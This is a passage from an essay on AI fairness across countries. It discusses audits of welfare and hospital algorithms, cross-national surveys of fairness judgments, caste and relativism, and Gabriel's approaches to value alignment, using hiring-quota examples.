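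The public audit is stronger evidence for outside inspection. Robot Laura warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, and each hospital's medical team helps set the alert thresholds. Despite this local adjustment, the system performed poorly for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its predictions of death were correct for 67.9% of the men it flagged and 39.3% of the women. It also missed a larger share of deaths among these women than among the reference group.

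### Whether money is the main obstacle

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the gap is "a funding problem", because auditors will acquire skills once someone pays for audits. About a dozen institutions supply most of the dedicated money for AI in development, an estimated $350 million to $600 million a year. As far as the two researchers know, none requires independent evaluation. They compare this with medicine, where clinical trial registrations tripled within two years after journal editors made registration a condition of publication.

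Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own cases complicate the claim. A funder paid for the child-welfare audit, and the public still learned nothing from it for six years. Elsewhere, they call state capacity "the binding constraint", because a landslide warning is useless if nobody can carry it to the village. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) also lists skills, agreed criteria and international cooperation among the needs of developing countries. Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, so it would benefit if funders took the advice.

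Money seems necessary, and it is probably the quickest thing to change. The most useful part of the proposal may be the contract terms attached to the funding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to secure the right to publish before an audit begins, when nobody yet knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

### The right to refuse

Some communities object to an AI system itself, and making it fairer would not satisfy them. Barcomb and colleagues want fairness testing to allow for "refusing algorithmic mediation altogether". They mention communities that may reject large language models because of the models' energy use, and residents whose city adopts predictive policing tools without their consent. Fairness testing usually begins after someone has decided to build or buy the system, so it does not account for either objection. Their position paper presents no new data, and its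 research agenda does not specify who could refuse or how.

Bismillah Bee could have refused Samagra Vedika only if Telangana had kept another way to claim rations. Nobody can individually opt out of predictive policing, because a patrol covers the whole street. Refusal there has to be collective, as in the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's campaigns in Los Angeles, which Ferrara cites. Collective refusal may override neighbours who want the patrols.

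In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) trace how a 2024 US federal memorandum added notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal for people affected by agencies' AI systems. Its replacement in April 2025 kept human oversight and appeal but dropped notice and the opt-out. Without notice, people may not know that an algorithm affected their case, which leaves the appeal of little use to them.

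Chaudhary (2026), in *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance*, argues for a right to human decision-making in India. The article opens with Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old who starved to death in 2017 after her family lost its ration card because it had not been linked to another record. Human decision-making would not be enough by itself, since Telangana's officials had discretion and, by the state's own account, some abused it. People would also need written reasons for decisions and someone independent to appeal to.

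### Whether reform has to come first

The calculation at the start of this section is a reason to doubt that institutions must always change first. If officials never correct wrongful rejections, halving the software's error rate halves the number of eligible households without food. Improving the model therefore helps most where wrongful rejections are least likely to be corrected. But without outside inspection, perhaps nobody will know the error rate or have any reason to reduce it.

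Measurement can also help bring about reform. LibTech India, a civil-society group, analysed records of tens of millions of wage payments under a rural jobs programme and documented delays and rejections by caste, without waiting for a new regulator. In Buenos Aires, two organisations challenged the city's face recognition system in court. The system was legally restricted to a list of fugitives, but court-ordered examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on it. In 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional, a result that depended on both the court's power to order the examinations and the evidence they produced.

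New institutions can also be superficial. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and examined 49 policy documents from 19 US states. North Carolina had rules that let officials see which AI systems the state runs, but its AI-specific procedures for challenging and correcting decisions were still advisory. One framework directs agencies to notify people AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right.

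Reform could take a long time in India. The country has no statutory impact assessment for algorithms, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that data-protection rules require some large data holders to commission annual audits. According to Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026), the government now says that India may need a dedicated AI law. Mehta reports in *Supreme Court Asks Centre To Consider Plea Flagging 'High-Risk' AI In Public Welfare* that the Supreme Court has asked the government to consider proposals for bias audits and human oversight of high-risk government systems.

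India has signed agreements with at least 24 countries on digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems. *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* (Rajkotwala and Jadhav, 2026) points out that no Indian statute sets out the safeguards for such systems. A country that adopts the software will have to supply its own safeguards.

Reform and measurement should therefore proceed together, except that a way to appeal should exist before a system can take away anyone's food or income.

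### What a developer can do without reform

A developer can build some recourse into the product and the contract, even though it cannot create a regulator. Rebelo's recommendations include consulting people before launch, running real pilots, keeping a paper alternative, publishing error and appeal rates, and setting deadlines for resolving complaints. A willing client could do all of this without a new law. By contrast, India's government introduced an attendance app under which rural labourers lost a day's wages if two photographs failed to upload. A LibTech researcher asked whether there had been a pilot and was told there had not. According to the researcher, officials then ran one at a single worksite.

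A low appeal rate may mean that the system makes few mistakes or that people are too frightened to complain. A developer can tell the difference by having someone visit a random sample of rejected households to check whether they were eligible. If 60 of 400 were, about 15% of rejections are wrong, give or take 3.5 percentage points. Larger samples could show whether this error rate differs by caste.

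The client should also keep providing benefits while a person checks each proposed rejection. If a check takes a month, an ineligible household receives one month of food it wasn't entitled to. Bee's family lost more than seven years of rations under a rule that stopped benefits before a check.

Some clients will refuse these terms. Amnesty International holds that a government must never deploy a system if it cannot effectively prevent the system's potential harm to human rights. A system whose decisions people cannot appeal is unsafe to supply, even when a less careful competitor would take the contract. The developer could instead offer to use the same matching software to find eligible households that are not receiving rations. A mistake would then lead an official to make an unnecessary visit, rather than cause a household to lose its food.

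## Whether fairness judgments differ between countries

Anyone who wants fairness interventions to follow public opinion, or the expectations of affected groups, assumes that these differ between countries. If Americans and Indians would divide the same 200 places in the same way, a toolkit could come with one constraint already chosen, and only the groups and the test data would need to change. The legal approach does not depend on opinions differing, because American and Indian law conflict whatever people in the two countries think.

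Two large studies have compared fairness judgments across countries. In one, people in four countries chose between fairness metrics, which is directly relevant here, but the data are weak. In the other, people in 60 countries decided how to share money between two strangers. Its data are much better, but they don't show which fairness metrics people prefer.

### Four metrics in four countries

Sasaki and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries: China, France, Japan and the United States. Respondents read explanations of quantitative parity (equal numbers from each group), demographic parity (equal selection rates), equal opportunity (equal selection rates among the qualified) and equalized odds (equal selection rates among the qualified and among the unqualified). The survey used plainer names for these, such as "Equal Number".

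Respondents then considered three decisions. A company is hiring sales staff from a pool with far more men than women, and men have sold more in the past. A teacher is awarding an art prize to pupils, some of whom may have had help from parents who are artists. A manager is giving mid-year awards in a firm that employs more men, though its women have sold more. For each decision, respondents rated all four metrics, then chose one or proposed a different rule.

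| | China | France | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the comprehension test, out of 1,000 | 512 | 240 | 496 | 284 |
| Leading choice | Equal opportunity in most scenarios | Quantitative parity | Equal opportunity in most scenarios | Equal opportunity in most scenarios |

Sasaki and colleagues found that Japanese and American respondents gave similar answers, while French respondents answered differently. The researchers had expected China to resemble Japan, and France to resemble the United States. A toolkit with one "Western" setting and one "Asian" setting would not have fitted this pattern of answers.

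The French preference for quantitative parity may reflect French policy. Sasaki and colleagues point to affirmative action there that aims for balanced representation. Since 2000, French law has required parties to field equal numbers of men and women in many elections. Sasaki and colleagues suggest two other explanations, that quantitative parity is the easiest metric to understand and that it came first on the list.

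The comprehension test results make it hard to rule out explanations other than culture. The test had eight questions, two on each metric, and the main analysis covers only the 1,532 people who got at least five right. People who failed chose quantitative parity more often than people who passed, and France had the fewest passes. In a country where few people pass, a larger share of those who do probably passed narrowly.

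Respondents could also pass the test without understanding all four metrics. Each question had four possible answers, so someone who guessed throughout had only a 3% chance of passing, but someone who understood the two simpler metrics and guessed the other four answers had a 68% chance. Passing therefore does not show that respondents could tell equal opportunity from equalized odds, and Sasaki and colleagues concede that some may not have. The English questionnaire added to the confusion by describing the equal-number rule for the art prize as selecting equal numbers "according to the ratio" of the two groups, which sounds more like demographic parity.

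In the first version of the paper, which Sasaki and colleagues posted in March 2024, the leading metric in China depended on the scenario. But in the May 2025 version, equal opportunity leads in most of the Chinese scenarios.

### How much country mattered

Sasaki and colleagues conclude that country influenced people's choices more than any other attribute. Gender made no significant difference in most scenarios, though men leaned slightly towards demographic parity. Religion mattered little within a country, while people of the same religion in different countries often chose differently. Age made a significant difference in all three scenarios when the researchers pooled the countries' data.

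These conclusions come from significance tests, which measure how surprising a difference would be if chance alone were at work. They do not measure how large it is. A common measure of size for this kind of table is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the usual test statistic for a table of counts, $n$ is the number of people, and $k$ is the number of groups or the number of options, whichever is smaller. With 1,532 people, four countries and five options, a difference between countries that would arise by chance once in a thousand times can have a V of only 0.085. A gender difference with a V just under 0.08 would narrowly miss the ordinary threshold for significance. A "highly significant" effect of country and a "non-significant" effect of gender could therefore be almost equally strong. This may not have happened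 here, but the significance tests cannot rule it out.

The comparisons within countries are weaker still, because the samples are smaller. In the first version, White, Black and Hispanic Americans made broadly similar choices. But a typical group of 284 Americans would include fewer than 40 Black people, and a percentage based on 40 people can easily be off by 15 points.

In each country, only 30% to 40% of respondents chose the same metric in all three scenarios. Sasaki and colleagues took this as a sign that the scenario had little influence, but the opposite interpretation seems at least as plausible, since most respondents switched at least once. Many Japanese respondents rejected all four metrics for the art prize, apparently because they thought a pupil's parents should be irrelevant to the prize. They were objecting to the choice of groups, which no metric could have fixed.

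In China, France and Japan, no more than half of any age group chose the same metric for the art prize or for the awards. A developer who used each country's most popular metric would therefore go against the choice of most people there.

### Six dollars in sixty countries

The evidence on sharing money is much stronger. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that the polling company Gallup ran in 2018 with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. An early presentation, *Fairness across the world* (2020), lists samples of at least 1,000 people per country, with 3,000 in India and over 3,600 in China.

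Two workers did a job online. One received six dollars and the other received nothing. A participant who had no stake in the matter then decided whether to move any of the money, and the decision affected what real workers were paid. Participants faced one of three conditions:

- In the luck condition, a lottery had picked the worker who got the money.
- In the merit condition, the more productive worker had got it.
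- In the cost condition, a lottery had picked the winner and moving money wasted half of it, so an equal split left each worker with two dollars.

If the workers end up with $x$ and $y$ dollars, the inequality that the participant has allowed is

$$\frac{|x-y|}{x+y}$$

This is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0 if the two split the money equally, and 1/3 if one ends up with four dollars and the other with two.

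Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, explain how the team turned these decisions into fairness views. Egalitarians think that all inequality is unfair. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. Libertarians accept both. Let $a_M$ be the share of a country's participants who accept inequality in the merit condition, and $a_L$ the share who accept it in the luck condition. Then

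$$\text{egalitarian}=1-a_M,\qquad \text{libertarian}=a_L,\qquad \text{meritocratic}=a_M-a_L$$

If 70% of people accept inequality from merit and 30% accept it from luck, the country is 30% egalitarian, 30% libertarian and 40% meritocratic. Each participant faced only one condition, so the method can estimate these shares for a population but cannot classify individuals.

### What people agreed on

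People across the world cared much more about the source of inequality than about the cost of removing it. Participants left far more inequality in place when the richer worker had earned the money. The cost of redistribution had a clear effect in only about a third of the countries. When asked about their own societies, people generally thought that inequality came more from luck than from merit.

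Countries disagreed mainly about luck. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the study's four economists, reported that participants in Norway allowed the least inequality and those in China the most. Norwegians usually split a lottery win between the workers, while Chinese participants often let the winner keep it. The libertarian view was most common in China and India, and Almås and colleagues found few meritocrats in either country.

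Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accept significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. The two countries have similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has many more libertarians and Norway has many more egalitarians. Even two rich Western countries can therefore disagree about how to treat inequality that results from luck.

The study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. In a press release on AlphaGalileo, Ingvild Almås described "a significant contrast between Western and non-Western societies". The share of meritocrats rises with national income (correlation 0.62), but income accounts for less than half of the variation. Almås and colleagues cannot tell whether meritocratic institutions produce meritocrats or the reverse. If views change as countries grow richer, the answers Indians gave in 2018 may be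 a poor guide to what they think now.

India's result can be reconciled with the claim by Bhatt and colleagues that Indian ideas of fairness are rooted in restorative justice, even though restorative egalitarians would not be expected to let a lottery winner keep everything very often. The two workers had no history together, so there was no past wrong to repair. An Indian who let the winner keep six dollars could consistently support quotas for Dalits.

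Some people counted as libertarians may not hold libertarian views either. Tungodden notes that people in some cultures do not believe in luck, because they think everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who sees the lottery result as deserved, or who prefers not to interfere with a stranger's pay, would leave the money alone and count as a libertarian. The difference between countries would still be real, but it would partly reflect different beliefs about how the world works.

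A separate survey avoids that difficulty by asking people about their politics. Science Norway's *Chinese are more right wing than Americans* reports that 20% of Chinese adults describe themselves as libertarians and think that the government should not redistribute income, a higher share than in the United States. A clear majority in China also thought it fair for people to be wealthier if others see them as more talented. China's results in the experiment are therefore probably not due only to the lottery.

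### When the differences appear

In *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested whether children in different countries already disagree about fairness. If they do, the differences are unlikely to come only from adult politics or recent events. The study used pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter offered each pair an unequal division of sweets, and one child could either accept it or refuse it, which left both children with none.

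In all seven societies, children came to refuse offers that gave them less than their partner. Only in Canada, Uganda and the United States did older children also refuse offers that gave them more. Resentment at getting less may therefore be close to universal, while willingness to give up an unfair advantage depends more on where a child grows up. Uganda's inclusion among these three countries is another reason to doubt a simple divide between Western and non-Western societies.

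*Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) studied how merit affects the way children share a reward. Pairs of children worked together, with one contributing more than the other, and then divided what they had earned. German children divided it almost exactly in proportion to the work. Children from a pastoralist society in Kenya, where elders hold authority, took no account of who had done more. Children from a partly hunter-gatherer group in Namibia shared more equally than the other two groups and gave merit only a small role.

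This gap is wider than the one in the adult study, where participants rewarded performance almost everywhere. The two African groups are small communities with unusual economies, and Almås and colleagues used national samples that would include very few people like them. Differences between small societies can be extreme even when those between nations are moderate, and software companies mostly deal with nations.

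Tungodden, Alexander Cappelen and Ranveig Falch followed up the contrast between China and Norway in *Acceptance of inequality between children*. Adults decided whether to even out rewards between two children, some as young as five. Chinese adults accepted almost as much luck-based inequality between five-year-olds as between adults, while Norwegian adults accepted close to none. Tungodden takes this to mean that people's views "start on day one", but the experiment measured what adults will accept on children's behalf. It shows how adults in each country are likely to treat children, and that treatment could pass the difference from one generation to the next.

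### Surveys about AI

Few cross-country surveys ask about AI and fairness together. The largest study of moral choices by machines is the Moral Machine experiment (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), an online game about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players nearly everywhere preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals, but the strength of other preferences varied. France again differed from the United States and grouped with Latin America. The players chose to visit the website and were mostly young men, and choosing between two sets of pedestrians is very different from making a loan decision.

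A more recent survey has too few people to compare countries. Eryilmaz (2026), in *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development*, surveyed 127 people recruited by professional computing societies in 11 European countries, counting Turkey. Country accounted for up to 12.5% of the variation in answers to a question, and profession for up to 5.6%. But with an average of fewer than 12 people per country, country would account for about 8% by chance alone. Profession, with five categories, would account for about 3%. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from having more countries than professions.

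Eryilmaz also asked respondents to judge existing AI, for example whether it is inclusive and free from discrimination. Two people who agree on what fair treatment is could still answer differently because one has encountered worse systems.

Other studies cover one country at a time. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, surveyed university students in Bangladesh about ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. Bangladesh badly needs such studies, but a survey of one country cannot show that its results are specific to that country.

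### Disagreement within a country

A country's average fairness judgment matters less if its people disagree widely. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans about an algorithm that helps judges decide on bail. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant, such as the current charge, past offences, age and race.

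Political views made the clearest difference. The average rating rose by about a quarter of a point with each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, so the two extremes were about one point apart. Gender, age, education and race had no significant effect overall. The sample was younger, better educated and more left-leaning than the American public, and it included few very conservative respondents.

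Ratings of some facts differed with experience. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than people who had not, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. These gaps are about half the distance between the political extremes on the same two facts. Only about 48 respondents had attended a bail hearing, even though Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had sought out people with experience of the courts, so a poll of the general public would include few such people. Attendance was not random, so attendees may have thought differently beforehand.

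Liberals and conservatives nevertheless ranked the eight facts in almost the same order. Both groups thought the current charge and adult record were the fairest to use, and age, gender and race the least fair. In the 60-country study, people in very different places similarly agreed that earned inequality is easier to accept than unearned inequality, but disagreed about how much unearned inequality to allow. If this pattern extends to fairness metrics, which is a guess, societies may differ less over which gaps are wrong than over the tolerance, meaning the largest acceptable gap.

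Fairness views also vary with class and age. Almås and colleagues report that 15-year-olds from poor and less educated Norwegian families are more likely to be egalitarian than other Norwegian teenagers. Most Norwegian children are egalitarian at ten and meritocratic from about twelve. Views can change in adulthood too. People who have been unemployed become less willing to accept that others have earned what they have. In an experiment, people who had lost a contest later gave more to other losers. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, people more exposed to war shared more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders.

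These findings complicate the idea of a national norm. Lending and welfare systems often affect poor and unemployed people most, and their views may differ from the national average. A system fitted to the average would then follow the views of people who seldom have to deal with it.

### From sharing money to choosing a metric

The 60-country study is good evidence that countries differ in their judgments of fairness, because its participants made real decisions in identical situations and the differences between countries were large. But it is little help in choosing a fairness metric for a particular country.

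The two workers were strangers whose gender, caste and religion were unknown, but every group metric compares people by such attributes. An egalitarian who always splits six dollars equally might want equal numbers from each group, equal rates across groups, or no attention to groups at all.

Which metric people prefer can also depend on what they believe caused the gap between groups. Suppose 50% of one group and 25% of another are qualified, as in the example of the 200 places. A meritocrat who attributes the gap to effort has reason to prefer equal opportunity, while one who attributes it to bad schools regards it as bad luck and has reason to prefer demographic parity. Two countries with the same fairness views could therefore choose different metrics because their schools differ, or because their citizens believe different things about the schools. Almås and colleagues note that people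 tend to hold beliefs about inequality that flatter their own position. A survey might then record a disagreement about facts, which better evidence could narrow, as a disagreement about values.

The results for China show how loose the connection is. Chinese and American participants had very different mixtures of views about sharing money, yet in the survey of metrics both groups favoured equal opportunity in most scenarios. These findings are compatible, because a libertarian also accepts rewards for performance. But nobody could have predicted China's preferred metric from its treatment of lottery winners. (The Chinese respondents in the metric survey were also much better educated than the Chinese public.)

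The survey of metrics is closer to what designers need, but it leaves out most of the places and groups that the dispute is about. It covers no country in South Asia, Africa or Latin America, and none where most people are Hindu or Muslim. Two of its scenarios compare men with women, and the third compares artists' children with other pupils. Sasaki and colleagues avoided race and ethnicity, partly because the majority and minority groups differ between countries. That makes the scenarios easier to compare, but it excludes caste and other divisions on which a society might have its own idea of fairness. Answers about gender may not show what people think is fair between castes, since someone who wants equal opportunity for men and women may well want a quota for Dalits.

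Fairness judgments do differ between countries in general, but this has not been shown in the settings where designers would apply local norms. A company cannot use these two studies to justify setting a different fairness constraint for each country. It would have better grounds for asking the people its system will affect, since differences within a country may matter as much as those between countries.

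### A study that could settle it

Researchers could settle most of this with one well-designed survey of far more than four countries. If countries were drawn at random, a survey of four could underestimate how widely fairness judgments vary between countries by a factor of nearly four. With 60 countries, the estimate would usually be within about a fifth of the true value.

Respondents would choose between outcomes instead of definitions. The options could be, for example, to give a group 50, 60, 80 or 95 of 200 places, with the number of qualified people and the loss of accuracy shown beside each. This would remove most of the comprehension problem. The researchers would randomly vary three things: whether the groups were men and women or a local majority and a local disadvantaged group, whether the gap in qualifications came from past exclusion, and whether the decision concerned a loan,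 a job or a university place. If countries still differed when all respondents were told the same cause of the gap, the difference would be hard to explain by beliefs about local history.

The study would need a large sample from each disadvantaged group. To measure a difference between Dalits and other Indians to within five percentage points, it would need about 770 people from each group. Scheduled Castes made up 16.6% of India's population in the 2011 census, so a random sample would have to include about 4,600 Indians to reach 770 Dalits, and recruiting Dalits separately would be cheaper.

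Each respondent would answer several scenarios and repeat some of them a month later. The researchers could then divide the variation in answers into four parts and calculate how much of it belongs to country:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{country}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{country}}+\sigma^2_{\text{group}}+\sigma^2_{\text{person}}+\sigma^2_{\text{occasion}}}$$

The terms in the denominator are the variation between countries, between groups within a country, between individuals within a group, and between one person's answers on different occasions. If differences between countries made up a large share of the total, that would support national defaults. If differences between groups within a country made up more, a national default would mean siding with one group against another. If most of the variation came from people changing their own answers, as the switching between scenarios in the four-country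 survey suggests it might, many people would have no settled preference between fairness constraints for a designer to respect.

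## Whose norms should bind

Even a perfect survey would not settle what a designer should do. Suppose it confirmed that many Indians accept unequal outcomes that come from luck, as the 60-country study suggests. It would not follow that an Indian bank may leave an unlucky group with fewer loans. As the philosopher Iason Gabriel explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), what people do or believe does not establish what ought to happen, because people can be mistaken.

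Fairness researchers already reason this way about stereotypes. Bhatt and colleagues asked annotators whether society widely holds a stereotype, not whether they believed it themselves. Developers collect stereotypes to catch models repeating them, and nobody concludes that a model should repeat the ones most people hold. A majority's opinion about who deserves a loan likewise shouldn't bind a model until someone gives a reason to defer to it.

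### When the local norm is the problem

Caste hierarchy is a local norm in India, both as established practice and, on some matters, as majority opinion. In a Pew Research Center survey of nearly 30,000 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020, 64% said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying into other castes. Ambedkar thought intermarriage was the real remedy for caste, and India's government has offered money to couples in which one partner is Dalit and the other is not. A matchmaking site that ranked candidates by caste would please many of its users and help keep the hierarchy in place.

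Designers who try to respect local values can accidentally reinforce local hierarchies. Sambasivan and colleagues suggest that Western researchers often overlook moral ideas that matter elsewhere, such as purity. But they also take Ambedkar as a guide, and he fought untouchability, which rests on ideas of purity and pollution. A designer who added purity to a list of Indian values without asking whose value it was could end up defending untouchability.

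Dominant castes imposed their values on Dalits, who had no part in choosing the caste hierarchy, although the phrase "value imposition" usually brings a foreign company to mind. Sambasivan and colleagues note that the anti-caste leaders Ambedkar and Periyar saw colonialism in India as older than British rule. Keeping a foreign standard out of India would leave the caste hierarchy in force.

### Relativism and the idea of a uniform culture

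Cultural relativism, in its simplest form, holds that whatever a society approves is right for that society. Designers who adopt it to avoid imposing norms would still be imposing one, because "respect each society's norms" is itself a rule for everyone, and a society that approved of conquest would have no reason to follow it. Simple relativism also makes every reformer wrong by definition. Ambedkar would have been mistaken about caste when he published *Annihilation of Caste*, and would have remained so until enough people agreed with him. Gabriel adds that simple relativism would let whoever happens to govern a territory decide how people use AI there.

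There are better reasons to defer to local norms. Outsiders often misunderstand those norms, and Gabriel notes that shared values help people cooperate and keep their relationships stable. These are good reasons for a foreign developer to be cautious, but they do not show that a norm is fair. The argument from cooperation is also weak for a group that does much of the work and gets little of the benefit.

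Relativism also works only if each society has one set of norms. Uma Narayan argues in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998) that some forms of relativism rely on an essentialist picture of culture, in which a culture's members share a fixed core of values. She warns other feminists against sharp contrasts between "Western" and "Third World" cultures, partly because powerful people choose which changes count as a betrayal of tradition. A bank makes that kind of choice if it adopts phone-based credit scoring but then rejects a caste audit as foreign to Indian culture.

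Her criticism applies to some research on AI fairness. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a review that contrasts collectivist, hierarchical societies in the East with individualistic, egalitarian ones in the West. If hierarchy defines Eastern societies, an Indian demand for equality looks foreign, even when it comes from Ambedkar. Countries can still differ on average, and Narayan's argument is consistent with that. The mistake is to assume that everyone in a country shares a common view, including the people it harms.

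### Law, majority, affected group and deliberating public

Indian law, Dalit organisations and majority opinion can diverge on quotas. The law does not require a private company that hires with AI to reserve jobs by caste, though Dalit organisations have campaigned for decades to extend reservations to private employers. Majority opinion is harder to determine. Many Indians are willing to let a lottery winner keep the money, which suggests that they would tolerate a gap between castes, but they could also support quotas as a remedy for past wrongs. In public universities, the law requires quotas that many of them might not have chosen.

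The best argument for following the law is that it is public and enforceable. A company can look it up, a rejected applicant can take the company to court, and voters can replace the people who wrote it. The law's main weakness is that it can be unjust. Until 2018, for example, Indian law made sex between men a crime. The law also has gaps, such as caste discrimination in private lending.

Majority rule counts each person's opinion equally, and more people end up living under rules they have endorsed. But a fairness intervention mostly protects people who can be outvoted. A majority has a fair claim to decide how much the country should pay for a remedy, and a much weaker claim to decide whether Dalits deserve equal treatment.

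The affected group has a claim to decide, because its members know the harm best and suffer most from a bad decision. Sambasivan and colleagues describe oppressed communities as the people to whom researchers have ethical responsibilities. But it is hard to say who speaks for them. In August 2024, India's Supreme Court allowed states to divide the Scheduled Castes' quota among smaller groups. Madiga activists had campaigned for this for thirty years, complaining that more advantaged Dalit castes were taking most of the places. Other Dalit organisations called a national strike against it. A developer who consulted only one side would have heard a sincere but incomplete answer. Applicants who lose a place to a quota are affected too, so "affected" has to mean something narrower, such as those whom the existing system disadvantages.

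A group's leaders can also oppress its members. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December* mentions a dispute over the Knanaya Catholics, a community that allegedly expels people who marry outside it. Deferring to the community's norms would mean siding with those who enforce this rule against any members expelled under it.

A deliberating public is a group of citizens who hear evidence and argue before they decide. Unlike a poll, it lets people correct their mistakes. Someone who blames laziness for a gap in qualifications may change their mind after hearing how the schools differ. But people bring their social rank into the discussion. The political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta explains in *What is constitutional morality?* that, for Ambedkar, constitutional government needs citizens who can separate a person from that person's views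 and trust an opponent to respect the rules. On Mehta's reading, Ambedkar thought caste made this impossible. If so, deliberation in India would work worst on caste, where it is most needed, unless the organisers protected people of lower rank.

None of the four should decide every question. Law has the best claim to be binding where it is clear and people can challenge it, but the affected group has the best claim to define the harm.

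### Three routes past moral disagreement

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, starts from the same difficulty on a larger scale. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, so even someone who discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone, and building it into AI would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements, and describes three ways to find them.

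One disputed constraint can test all three. Suppose the 1,000 people applying for 200 places in the earlier example want jobs at an Indian company, and group B consists of Dalits. Should the company's hiring model have to satisfy demographic parity, which gives Dalits 80 jobs, or only equal opportunity, which gives them 50?

#### Human rights

An overlapping consensus is agreement on a principle among people who accept it for different reasons. Gabriel thinks human rights may qualify, since philosophers have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points. He doubts that a society's own consensus is enough, because some widely supported practices are oppressive and AI may be too global to divide neatly by country. For example, a platform that ranks Indian and German applicants for the same remote job cannot follow each country's norm separately.

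The relevant treaty is the 1965 convention on racial discrimination, which India ratified in 1968 and the United States in 1994. It forbids discrimination based on descent. The UN committee that monitors the treaty interprets "descent" to include caste, though India's government disagrees. The treaty also permits temporary "special measures" for disadvantaged groups.

So human rights forbid the company to reject someone for being Dalit, at least on the committee's reading. They permit demographic parity without clearly requiring it. This fits Gabriel's warning that negative rights, which forbid harm, have wide support but give little guidance about goals. Positive rights, such as a right to education or health care, give more guidance and have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, and it is unclear how they apply to a company's software.

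#### The veil of ignorance

The second route comes from John Rawls, who imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, so that nobody can favour themselves. Gabriel suggests that such people would want AI to be safe, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most.

In the hiring example, someone behind the veil has a 20% chance of a job under every constraint, because there are always 200 jobs for 1,000 people. The average chance therefore cannot decide the matter. Rawls thought that people choosing under such uncertainty would try to make the worst position as good as possible, but the answer depends on how they describe the positions:

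| Constraint | Jobs for Dalits | Chance in the worse-off caste group | Chance among the qualified in the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative parity | 100 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Demographic parity | 80 | 20% | 40% |
| Equal opportunity | 50 | 12.5% | 50% |

A chooser who compares the two caste groups picks demographic parity, since neither group then falls below 20%. One who compares the qualified people in each group picks equal opportunity. If being unqualified also counts as a position, the worst chance is zero in every row, and only something like a lottery would raise it. If Dalits count as the worst-off because of their lives outside the hiring process, the chooser may prefer to give them all 100 jobs that their qualified applicants could fill.

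The economist Amartya Sen's criticism of Rawls, which Sambasivan and colleagues refer to, anticipates this result. In Sen's best-known illustration, three children claim one flute. One can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. Each claim rests on an impartial reason, so the dispute would remain even if everyone set aside self-interest. Sen also doubted that impartiality within one society was enough, because people who share a prejudice may carry it behind the veil of ignorance. He wanted them to consider how their practices looked to people elsewhere. On this view, a foreign critic of caste can be useful without having any authority to decide.

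#### Social choice

The third route is to combine people's opinions by a fair procedure, either by adding up their preferences or by having them discuss and vote. Gabriel mentions a well-known obstacle: no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of mild conditions. For example, suppose three equal blocs of voters rank the constraints like this:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
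|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity | Quantitative parity |
| Bloc 2 | Demographic parity | Quantitative parity | Equal opportunity |
| Bloc 3 | Quantitative parity | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |

Two of the three blocs prefer equal opportunity to demographic parity, two prefer demographic parity to quantitative parity, and two prefer quantitative parity to equal opportunity, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

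Such cycles may be rare with fairness constraints. Bloc 3's ranking is odd because it most wants 100 jobs for Dalits but prefers 50 to 80. If voters prefer whichever number is closer to their own favourite, the cycle disappears, and the median voter's favourite beats every alternative.

The greater danger is that the majority will simply outvote Dalits. Scheduled Castes are 16.6% of the population, so if three in five of everyone else favoured equal opportunity, they would make up just over half of all voters and win even if every Dalit voted for demographic parity. Voting has one advantage over the other two routes, which Gabriel calls legitimacy. Because people have actually endorsed the result, it can bind them in a way that a philosopher's argument cannot.

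In this case, the three routes work best together. Human rights rule out hiring that penalises Dalits, and the veil of ignorance exposes choices about which positions to compare. Someone still has to choose between 50 and 80, and a vote can settle that with some authority if the first two routes have limited what the majority may choose.

### Constitutional morality in India

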